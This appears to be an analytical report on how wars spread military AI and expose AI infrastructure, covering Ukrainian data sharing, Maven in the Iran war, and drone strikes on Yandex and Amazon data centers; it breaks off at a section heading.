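An army that can't buy a weapon may be able to capture one and copy it. The United States captured an Iranian Shahed drone, worked out how it was made and built its own version, LUCAS, which American forces in the Middle East now use. The strongest power copied a much weaker one because the weaker one had the cheaper weapon, whereas Waltz expected states to copy the strongest. Kempkey and colleagues report that analysts fear Iran could do the same with captured American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis and to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.

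LUCAS shows that armies copy cheap airframes. It is weaker evidence that they copy AI, because the basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew sets before launch. An army that captured a drone with target recognition and managed to extract its trained model wouldn't need to train one to recognize the same targets. But a Ukrainian model is trained to recognize Russian vehicles, so Russia would gain mostly by studying how to hide from it. Russia would still need its own images of Ukrainian targets to train a model that could attack them.

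### Sharing the data instead of the weapon

Ukraine has moved faster in sharing its data, perhaps because this takes no weapons away from its own troops. In June 2025, Britain arranged for its manufacturers to receive front-line data, mainly so that they could build drones for Ukraine. Ukraine opened its data more widely in March 2026. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, Fedorov, then the defense minister, described this as an exchange in which partners get real data for their models and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner.

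The exchange takes place on Avengers Labs, a training platform built around 5 million labeled battlefield images, most of them from DELTA. Partners train their own models there in a secure environment and use the results, but can't access the images directly, according to the ministry's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Ukraine can therefore let an ally train models without handing over the images. It can't easily take back a model a partner has trained, but it keeps some influence because the partner will need newer images as Russia changes its vehicles and camouflage.

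Britain became the first foreign partner in August 2026. Averre reports that 92 British defense companies applied to use the platform and 12 got access. That suggests demand, although applying takes much less commitment than buying. In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies.

The first British projects show that war data can be used far from the battlefield. One uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fiber-optic cables into an AI-enabled sensor. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, the sensor is due to guard a British defense site against protesters and hostile spies, and could also be used at prisons, airports and railways. Another project explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. A defense source told Janes that the two governments are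 planning more projects.

Denmark joined in November. It plans to develop models that its own and Ukraine's forces can use, but B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) reports that the Danish defense ministry hasn't said what these models will do or when they will be ready. Denmark can now train models on the data, but its soldiers may not use the results for years.

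Private companies also take the data abroad. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. A model trained on footage of Russian armor in Ukrainian fields and tree lines may do badly against different vehicles in a desert or at sea, so its users will have to test it in those settings before they rely on it.

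### What Russia, Iran, North Korea and China exchange

Kempkey and colleagues, drawing on research from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write that Russia, Iran, North Korea and China have formed a military and technological community since the war in Ukraine began. The four countries trade battlefield lessons, develop systems together and help each other get around sanctions.

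By one estimate, Russia gets about four-fifths of its drones' critical electronics from China. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers to Alabuga, a Russian industrial zone that builds Shahed-type drones. If they go, they will learn how to run a production line, the kind of tacit knowledge that Andrea and Mauro Gilli consider hardest to steal. Iran learns how its designs perform against modern air defenses, and has applied those lessons to systems it later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

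These examples are good evidence that drones, parts and manufacturing skill move among the four countries, but none involves a trained model or target recognition software. Some software may have moved unnoticed, since it leaves fewer traces than a shipment of engines. Not every Shahed should be counted as a case of AI spreading, though descriptions of this exchange make this mistake easy.

### Maven in the Iran war

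The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed other armies a different kind of AI. Maven, the American targeting system that Palantir now supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Armies that still prepare their target lists by hand have an obvious reason to want a similar system.

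One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which has been fighting the Pentagon in court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this one.

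These explanations can all be partly true, and they have different implications for an army that wants its own Maven. If the intelligence was out of date, a human analyst could have made the same mistake, and better software alone would not have prevented it. If officers ignored warnings, the fault was in their procedures. Relying too much on AI would be the most serious problem for a buyer, because the speed that makes the system attractive also leaves people less time to check each target. The 1,000 strikes therefore demonstrated Maven's speed but not its accuracy.

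### Skill and AI in the hands of armed groups

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars other than those between great powers make catastrophic terrorism more harmful. They estimate expected harm by multiplying the rate of attempted attacks by the share that succeed and the severity of the successful ones. War-zone experience should mainly raise the share that succeed, because training makes people more capable without giving them a new motive.

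They state their conclusions using a British intelligence yardstick that ties phrases to ranges of probability. "Likely or probable," for example, means roughly 55 to 75 percent. They consider it likely that capabilities from war zones will raise the success rate in the near term, and highly likely as AI advances. They think an increase in severity is unlikely for now, but a realistic possibility later.

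Kempkey and colleagues based these ratings on case studies and earlier research, not a statistical estimate, and they acknowledge the ratings' limits. The scale was designed for single events, such as whether a government will fall, but here it describes whether a rate will rise, so a tiny increase would count as much as a huge one. They also assume that armed groups will get AI capable enough to matter, and don't try to forecast whether that will happen. They have moderate confidence in this part of their argument because they have good evidence that people and weapons move, but only infer that AI will follow.

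Even the evidence that trained people spread drone skills from Ukraine is mixed. Mexican cartels' drone attacks had already risen steeply before reports emerged that cartel operatives had trained in Ukraine. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024. According to the same reporting, this help played only a modest role. The group had been making drones since 2019. In both cases, Ukraine's war can at most have improved an existing drone force. Iran's deliveries to the Houthis and Hezbollah are a clearer example of a state equipping armed groups, but they too consist of weapons and know-how.

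Armed groups can get basic AI without fighting in a war, because anyone can download open-weight models that recognize objects in images. A war zone mainly gives them practice in using such technology against an enemy. That advantage could shrink if on-board software takes over the hardest part of flying a drone, because groups would need fewer skilled pilots. What they can download or buy may then matter more than where their members have fought.

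### Would armies have bought these systems anyway?

Drones, including armed ones, were already spreading fast in the decade before 2022. AI for targeting also predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, since Horowitz was writing about Project Maven in 2018. The United States would very probably have had a version of Maven in 2026 even if Russia had never invaded.

Kempkey and colleagues cite rising spending on autonomous systems as one sign that wars speed the spread of military AI, but spending would also rise if every army were adopting the technology simply because it had become cheap. Total budgets are too coarse to show which explanation is right. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $500 million for AI-guided drones in a single year, that would be less than 0.1% of its budget.

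Researchers could learn more from individual contracts. For each purchase, they would need to know when the army first set out the requirement, whether the supplier had a combat record, and how directly a war threatened the buyer. If combat matters, armies should have brought forward their plans after 2022 and paid more for systems proven in war, and both changes should be larger in countries near Russia or Iran than in, say, South America. If armies would have bought the same things anyway, the requirements should date from before the war and purchases should rise at similar rates everywhere. Kempkey and colleagues don't make this comparison.

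The Gulf states come closest to a natural test of whether being attacked makes a government seek drone defenses more than watching another country's war does, but the result is ambiguous. They could watch Ukraine fight Shaheds from 2022 onward, yet OSW reports that the conflict in their own region increased interest in Ukrainian defenses against drones. This suggests that being attacked has the stronger effect, which fits Fuhrmann and Horowitz's finding that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones. However, Ukraine barely exported weapons before 2026, so the Gulf states may have wanted its interceptors earlier but been unable to buy them.

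Combat's effect on the spread of military AI probably also varies with the kind of AI. Small computers and vision software would have made on-board target recognition cheap even without a war, though armies might have waited several more years to use it. The war did more to advance interceptors that hunt Shahed drones, because few armies had faced such drones in large numbers. The training data has no close peacetime substitute, because an army at peace can photograph its own tanks on a training ground but can't collect millions of images of Russian forces trying to hide from drones.

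## Did bombing Russia's data centers set back its AI?

Ukrainian drone strikes in October 2026 probably set Russian AI back, but by less than early reports suggested. The drones hit the sites that housed Russia's most powerful publicly known supercomputer and two others like it. Yandex, which owns the supercomputers, says that all three survived. If so, Russia loses the use of them only until Yandex has moved and restarted them, and most of the damage was to ordinary cloud computing.

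### The strikes from September to December

Russia struck first, hitting a Kyiv office building on September 25 that housed a data center of the telecom company Datagroup. Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites. The next day, Russia hit a Cosmonova data center in a different Kyiv office building. Cosmonova had to shut the center down, which interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Russia's Defense Ministry said that such centers process intelligence data for Ukraine's armed forces, then posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox."

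Ukraine's strikes began less than two weeks later. The dates below come from ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

| Date | Site | Main user | Known effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Completely halted; housed two supercomputers |
| October 9 | Kaluga region | Yandex | Partly disabled |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Completely offline; housed the third supercomputer |
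| October 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Extent of damage undisclosed |
| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Extent of damage undisclosed |

The Sasovo data center is inside a machine-tool plant (The Insider, *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack*, 2026), but the strikes that followed make it unlikely that Ukraine was aiming at the plant. Kyiv describes the attacks as retaliation for Russia's (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026). President Zelensky didn't claim the first two strikes but said "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala, *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, 2026).

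Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centers, but it lost all or part of three within four days. Antoniuk reports that its network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal after the first strike. The later strikes worsened the disruption. Yandex's virtual assistant, Alisa, had lasting problems, and some courts reportedly canceled or postponed sessions.

The Balakovo strike is harder to assess. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) describes the target as the country's leading data center, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says it was still under construction. If so, Russia lost computing capacity it expected to have later, and the strike would have had little effect on current services.

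Both countries have since had to plan for more attacks. In November, Yandex's cloud business opened new sites at undisclosed locations and made backups the default for its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. On December 7, Russia's Defense Ministry said it had hit a data center in Kharkiv that belonged to the telecom company Ukrtelecom and provided communications for Ukrainian forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the ministry has an interest in presenting the target as military.

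### How fire and smoke damage servers

A drone strike can ruin servers that neither the explosion nor the fire reaches. Water from fire-suppression systems can damage them, as happened at Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Smoke was the greater worry at Yandex's sites, because the company cools its servers with outside air, which fans pull in through filters and push past the racks.

Four computing specialists explained how smoke can damage servers to the Russian-language outlet T-invariant, whose article Meduza republished on October 15. The carbon in soot conducts electricity, and the metal lines on a server board are so close together that small particles can connect them and cause a short circuit. Smoke also leaves chemicals that corrode the metal. The specialists thought cleaning the equipment could take months.

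Liquid cooling protects the electronics better because it removes heat without blowing as much outside air over them. Yandex began installing it in the summer of 2026, adding racks with heat exchangers to avoid rebuilding its data centers. The specialists doubted that it had finished at every site.

They were convinced that the computing equipment had suffered serious damage, but they inferred this mainly from how the buildings were cooled. They acknowledged that the damage depended heavily on the condition of the filters. It also depended on how long the fans kept running. If a strike cut the power early, the fans would have drawn in less smoke.

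### What happened to the three supercomputers

Yandex uses the three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, to train AI, including its language model YandexGPT. Chervonenkis, the fastest, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. In November 2021, it ranked 19th in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

Their combined speed gives a rough idea of how many AI chips were at risk. On Linpack, the standard test for the Top500, Chervonenkis reached 21.53 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), Galushkin 16.02 and Lyapunov 12.81, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026). If all three get the same speed from each chip, they have about 3,700 A100s in total. By comparison, Microsoft alone bought nearly 500,000 AI chips in 2024, according to RFE/RL (2025).

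On October 26, eleven days after Meduza republished the specialists' warnings, Yandex said the strikes hadn't damaged any of the three machines. It said it was already setting them up at new locations, where they would again support its services and train AI. It didn't say when they would restart.

Yandex knows the condition of its machines better than outside specialists do, but it had a strong reason to reassure customers and investors, and it withdrew its annual revenue forecast around the same time. Radio Svoboda reported the machines' survival only as the company's claim. On balance, Yandex's statement is better evidence than the specialists' inference, but it doesn't rule out later failures, since corrosion takes time. A new Linpack benchmark result for each machine would be much more convincing.

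If Yandex is wrong about the damage, replacing the chips will be hard. The A100 is an American design, and sanctions prevent Russia from simply ordering more. RFE/RL reported in 2025 that companies in China and India were wary of selling such chips to Russia because they feared being sanctioned themselves. Russia imported some through countries such as Kazakhstan, but slowly and in small quantities.

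Other chips could replace Nvidia's for some AI tasks. Computerra's *Альтернативы NVIDIA уже выгоднее в отдельных ИИ-задачах, но не полная замена* (2026) describes how the Russian technology company T1 tested more than 20 AI models on alternatives to Nvidia's chips. In some tests of assistants that work with documents, running the models cost 2 to 2.5 times less than on Nvidia chips, with answers of similar quality. T1 still found no full replacement for Nvidia. The tests involved running finished models, so they don't show that Yandex could easily train new ones on other chips.

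### What the damage figures measure

The most widely quoted figures describe data centers in general, so they are poor measures of the loss to AI. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) says the sites hit in October held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. The newspaper links this figure to Benson's article of October 12, which came out before the strikes on Balakovo and St. Petersburg, so it probably covers only Yandex's three sites.

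The 11 percent also can't be a share of all the computing in Russia. Kaluga, Yandex's largest site, has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Even if the other two sites were as large, the three would have 189 megawatts, or 4.5 percent of the 4.2 gigawatts that Russia's grid operator counts. Much of the 4.2 gigawatts is cryptocurrency mining, so the 11 percent figure probably excludes mining. It also appears to include the whole Kaluga site, though the strike disabled only part of it.

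The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing experts, estimated that replacing Yandex's damaged equipment would take about six months. But most services were back by November 11, partly because Yandex could move work to other sites.

Yandex permanently lost some of its customers' data. It restored access to 97.16 percent and said that it couldn't recover the other 2.84 percent, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) treats the 2.84 percent as a share of all customer data in Yandex Cloud and estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of only the data that the strikes affected, which would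 make the loss smaller.

None of these figures measures how much AI compute Russia lost. Training a large model takes many AI chips working together, while an ordinary cloud server can store files or run a shop's website without any. Sasovo and Vladimir housed both ordinary servers and supercomputers, so a strike there could destroy thousands of servers and leave the supercomputers intact, which is roughly what Yandex says happened. A fire that ruined only the supercomputers would barely change the 11 percent but would do far more harm to Russian AI.

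### Why Russia had more to lose than Ukraine

In the first months of the 2022 invasion, Ukraine's government put much of the country's most important data out of Russia's reach by moving core systems to American cloud providers. Ukraine's largest bank reportedly did the same. Russia kept its data at home. Its laws require companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and Western sanctions have made foreign services hard to use. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by the Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL), led by Vili Lehdonvirta of Aalto University, concludes that these differences probably leave Russia more vulnerable than Ukraine to attacks on data centers.

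The laws and sanctions also shielded Yandex from foreign competition. More than 50,000 businesses use its cloud, and it also provides services such as maps, email and payments. When its data centers stopped, the failures spread to Sberbank's AI assistant, a property website and the website of St. Petersburg's airport. Taxi and food delivery apps failed as far away as Kyrgyzstan.

This concentration has limits. Yandex moved some of its work to three other Russian cloud providers, so those providers had some spare capacity. Only about 5 percent of the Russian public-sector web domains that DIESL examined appear to depend directly on Yandex for email or content delivery. The researchers don't know where the Russian state keeps its most important systems or how much it relies on Chinese cloud providers, so they may be underestimating or overestimating how exposed the government is.

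President Putin wants "sovereign" AI, which Russia can build and run without depending on foreign suppliers. Keeping computers in Russia prevents foreign cloud companies from cutting off access, but it also puts the computers within range of Ukrainian drones. Ukraine stores data abroad to protect it from Russian missiles, so it depends on its allies and their companies remaining willing to host that data. Its data centers at home are still exposed, as the shutdown at Cosmonova showed.

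DIESL's argument is stronger for government records and banking than for AI, because copying a database to another country is much easier than finding thousands of AI chips there. Russia could perhaps rent some computing from a friendly neighbor. In late November, Kazakhstan's president expressed support for Yandex and Sberbank in the Kazakh market while his country develops its own AI infrastructure, УНН reported. His support doesn't necessarily mean Kazakhstan would rent them AI chips, which could bring sanctions.

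### How much work does Russia lose?

A country that loses a share f of its AI compute for T months loses f × T months of work. If half its compute stops working for four months, for example, it loses two months of work.

For Russia, we can only guess at f. RFE/RL cited a source with inside knowledge, who said Sberbank had gathered about 9,000 AI chips since February 2022, but it couldn't confirm the figure. If Russia had only those chips and the 3,700 in Yandex's three supercomputers, the supercomputers would hold 29 percent of the total. The true share is probably lower, because other companies have AI chips and Yandex probably has more elsewhere. We also counted every chip equally, though newer ones are much faster than the A100.

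The following table gives the months of work lost for two values of f and three of T. The figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Share of AI compute lost | Two months, to move and restart undamaged machines | Six months, to repair them with available parts | Three years, if replacements are blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 30 percent | 0.6 | 1.8 | 10.8 |

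Blocked resupply makes a large difference because it lengthens T. Suppose smoke had ruined all 3,700 chips and Yandex could replace them only as fast as Sberbank reportedly acquired its own. Sberbank's 9,000 chips over about three years come to 250 a month, so Yandex would need roughly 15 months to replace all 3,700. If it put each chip to work on arrival, the shortage would average half its initial size. With f at 30 percent, the loss would be a little over two months of work.

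Even after Russia returned to its earlier number of chips, it would still have fewer than it would have had without the strikes. If it can get only 250 chips a month, each replacement would otherwise have added to its total. Russia would stay 3,700 chips short until the lost chips would have become useless anyway. A company that can buy freely avoids this by ordering replacements on top of its planned purchases. The same fire can therefore set back a country with limited supply for years, but one that can buy freely for only months. However, the A100 dates from 2020, so the lost chips may not have had many useful years left.

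The formula can overstate the harm to research, because a laboratory that loses a third of its computers will cancel its least useful experiments first and can download open-weight models instead of training its own. But the formula also leaves out the time engineers spend moving equipment and recovering data.

### How far behind, and compared with whom?

Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race." T-invariant's article warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan as early as November. In the Council on Foreign Relations' October 16 article, Connor Martin expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race because Russia was far from leading it.

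Much of this disagreement comes from different comparisons. Martin compares Russia with the United States and China, and cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia was already as much as three to five years behind them. Based on the highest six-month figure in the table, the strikes would add about two months to that gap of 36 to 60 months. Klimarev is right that Russia is far behind, but nearly all of the gap existed before the strikes.

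Russia could still have fallen behind its own earlier plans. Martin expected a setback because the A100s would be hard to replace, and T-invariant's specialists spoke of a setback of years for the same reason. Both assessments came before Yandex said that the chips had survived. If Yandex is telling the truth, most of the argument for a setback of years no longer holds, apart from whatever Russia lost at Balakovo and St. Petersburg.

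The comparison with Kazakhstan is weaker. Kazakhstan's national supercomputer, Alem.Cloud, has ranked 86th in the Top500, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*. Losing Yandex's machines could have put Russia below Kazakhstan in a ranking of supercomputers. But the Top500 measures how fast computers solve a standard set of equations, not how good a country's models are or how widely its companies use them.

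Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity, and many engineers had left after the 2022 invasion. If Jeffrey Ding is right, the loss of engineers could matter more than a few months without supercomputers. The strikes could still slow the use of AI across the economy if Russian businesses become reluctant to rely on the cloud, but most services returned quickly, which makes that less likely.

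The strikes probably had even less effect on the AI that Russia uses at the front. The Lancet drone carries its own computer, so it doesn't need a working data center when it attacks. Training its software takes computing power, but far less than training a large language model.

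## Does the threat of attack change where AI is built?

So far, the threat of attack seems to have changed how the Gulf states build AI data centers more than whether they build them. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers there in March 2026, and the United Arab Emirates is reportedly redesigning a much larger AI campus as a result. Work on the campus's first buildings continued, but it is less clear whether American companies will commit to the rest.

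### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Drones hit Amazon data centers in the first days of March, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to DefenseScoop, this was probably the first publicly confirmed combat strike on a very large data center run by an American company. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they attacked Amazon because it supports the US military.

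Accounts differ on how many sites were damaged. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) counts three in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's March 3 notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), lists only three in total, two in the UAE that drones struck directly and one in Bahrain damaged by a drone that landed nearby. ThaiCERT probably mistook Amazon's total for the UAE count and then added Bahrain.

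The outage was worse than the number of damaged buildings suggests. Each Amazon cloud region contains several "availability zones," each made up of one or more data centers. Customers can spread their work across zones so that a fire in one doesn't stop their services. The strikes badly impaired two of the UAE region's three zones at once. According to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), this is why standard cloud backup failed. Amazon later said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand."

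Iranian drones struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in April, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026). A second zone failed that month, and the whole Bahrain region went offline. On April 30, Amazon said repairs would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026).

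On September 15, Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) quotes both notices. The notices cover an entire region and a zone, each of which can include several buildings, although the Council on Foreign Relations describes the loss as being at two facilities. The UAE notice, copied in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, also lists the third UAE zone as affected, although that zone was working normally in early March. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

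The services that Amazon listed as disrupted in March were mainly storage, databases and rented servers. Amazon didn't mention AI chips in its notices, so they are weak evidence of how much AI compute the Gulf lost. But the strikes showed anyone planning an AI data center there that Iran was willing to attack data centers and able to hit several at once.

### The redesign of the Emirati campus

The largest such plan is the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt project announced during President Trump's 2025 visit. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads it. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

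In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the site, whose location wasn't public, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under Iranian attack during the war. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

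Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was quietly revising its AI data center plans. The article, which The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), relies on six unnamed people, including a US official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the single ten-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering building some of these underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three sources said the redesign included air defenses with interceptors and jamming equipment.

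Reuters couldn't determine how close the plan was to final, or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42 responded that work was "progressing as planned," while the project's details were "subject to continuous review." G42's statement is compatible with the Reuters report, because two of the sources expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection and only the later phases to be dispersed.

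By December 8, Khazna, G42's data center company, had finished the two buildings for the first phase, which will hold 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna was starting to test the site's systems before customers use it and was preparing for the next phase. OpenAI had promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the 200 megawatts would go live in 2026, so the project is either on time or slightly late.

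The buildings may not have a tenant. In mid-September, two Russian state outlets reported that OpenAI had paused its plans to lease a data center in the UAE (ПРАЙМ, *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ*, 2026; RT en Español, *OpenAI suspende proyecto de servidores de IA en un país*, 2026). Russian state media have an interest in American setbacks, but the story appears to come from the Financial Times. If the report is right, OpenAI had not signed a lease by then. A few days earlier, OpenAI had told Reuters only that it was making "good progress" with the UAE on infrastructure.

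OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, according to a November 2 report, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) lists agreements on energy, investment and public services, but no data center lease.

### How risk enters the choice of a site

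A company choosing a site compares the cost of land, power and construction with what it might lose there. Take a site that costs $30 billion, as Stargate UAE does, and assume for illustration that it loses a fifth of its original value each year for five years. Let p be the chance in any year that an attack destroys it. The chance that this happens in the third year is (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p, because the site has to survive the first two, and the owner would lose the remaining $18 billion of value. Multiplying the chance of destruction in each year by the value lost, then adding the results for all five years, gives the expected loss.

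| Yearly chance of destruction | Chance of destruction within five years | Expected loss | Share of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | $0.9 billion | 3 percent |
| 5 percent | 23 percent | $4.2 billion | 14 percent |
| 10 percent | 41 percent | $7.9 billion | 26 percent |

If cheap energy and fast permits made the Gulf site $3 billion cheaper than one in a safe country, a yearly risk of about 3.5 percent would cancel the saving. Nobody knows the real risk, which depends mostly on whether the war resumes. The example leaves out the income a company would lose while it rebuilds and the customers who wouldn't come back.

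Insuring against this risk adds a yearly cost. At a 5 percent risk, an insurer would have to charge at least $1.5 billion in the first year to break even. It would probably charge more, because a single war can destroy many insured sites at once. The Council on Foreign Relations says the cost of insuring data centers in the Middle East is rising. Insurance pays the owner back, but replacement chips may take months to arrive.

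Protecting a site, for example with blast-resistant concrete or interceptors, is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. In the example, spending $1.5 billion to cut the yearly risk from 5 percent to 1 percent would reduce the expected loss by $3.3 billion. If the same money cut the risk only to 4 percent, the reduction would be $0.8 billion, less than the owner spent. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) casts doubt on whether such measures reliably stop long attacks by swarms of cheap drones, or attacks on the power supply. If a government pays for the air defense, as the UAE might, the calculation looks better to the company, but the total cost is the same.

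*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommended dispersal within days of the March strikes. If the owner splits the $30 billion site into five equal ones, each with a 5 percent yearly risk, the expected loss is still $4.2 billion, but the owner is far less likely to lose everything at once. How much less likely depends on whether the attacks are independent, and in a war they usually aren't. Iran damaged three of Amazon's data centers at almost the same time, and Ukraine hit three of Yandex's within four days. Dispersal reduces the expected loss only if the smaller sites are harder to find or less tempting to attack, and it leaves more sites to defend.

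Dispersing data centers also makes it harder to train large AI models, because the chips work best close together, with very fast connections between them. Inference, the work of answering users' questions, is much easier to divide among sites, so a dispersed Emirati network would suit it better than training.

An AI company can back up its model weights abroad as cheaply as any other file. But to serve as many users after losing a Gulf site, it also needs spare chips elsewhere, which sit idle or do less important work until then. During the March outage, Amazon advised customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. AI companies could follow that advice only if those regions had enough spare AI chips.

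Distance from the enemy helps less than it used to, since cheap drones can fly hundreds of miles. The UAE's mountains offer natural protection, but they are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Distance from military bases may matter as much as distance from the enemy. A site next to Al Dhafra Air Base could benefit from the base's air defenses, but it could also be hit in attacks meant for the base.

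### Has the Gulf lost its appeal?

Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states, which had long advertised themselves as safe havens. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that neither Amazon nor its competitors in the region can reasonably promise customers that the disruptions won't happen again. It expects the region to remain risky even after the war ends.

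The opposing view is that large companies have too much at stake to leave. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said they "aren't going to walk away" from Gulf investment. The war also didn't remove the reasons companies came, which Brookings lists as cheap energy, permissive rules on where to build, and sovereign wealth funds (state investment funds) that can pay for much of the construction.

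The actions of companies and governments since March partly support each view. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna had finished its first two buildings on the campus and was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate. But construction on the campus began before the war, and finishing a half-built data center is often cheaper than abandoning it. The preparations for the next phase are better evidence of continuing confidence, though on the part of G42 rather than an American tenant.

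Amazon has said it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE. It has made a much weaker commitment to Bahrain, promising long-term support and an update in early 2027. It plans $220 billion of capital spending worldwide in 2026, including about $18 billion for data centers in Louisiana. Amazon announced $12 billion of the Louisiana spending in February, before the drones hit its sites, and would probably have planned most of the rest without a war, so this spending doesn't show that the company is moving to safer places.

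The war probably contributed to OpenAI's reported pause, but we can't tell how much. In April, OpenAI paused a similar project in Britain, where data centers were not being bombed. It cited regulation and energy costs, and was cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI leased the campus from the SoftBank company in August. That campus is twice the planned size of the whole Emirati one, so OpenAI may need the Gulf less than it did.

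Some of the money announced since March also goes from the Gulf to the United States. Lee reports that funds in the region were discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. If they do, the deal will show that Gulf investors want a share of American AI, but not that American companies want to build in the Gulf, since OpenAI could spend the money on data centers elsewhere.

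Companies haven't abandoned the projects they had already started, but there is much less evidence that they are committing to large new ones. A signed lease from an American company for the later phases of the campus would be good evidence that the Gulf has kept its appeal. If G42 keeps building but only Emirati customers move in, the threat will have changed who uses the campus without stopping construction.

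### Who gains and who loses access

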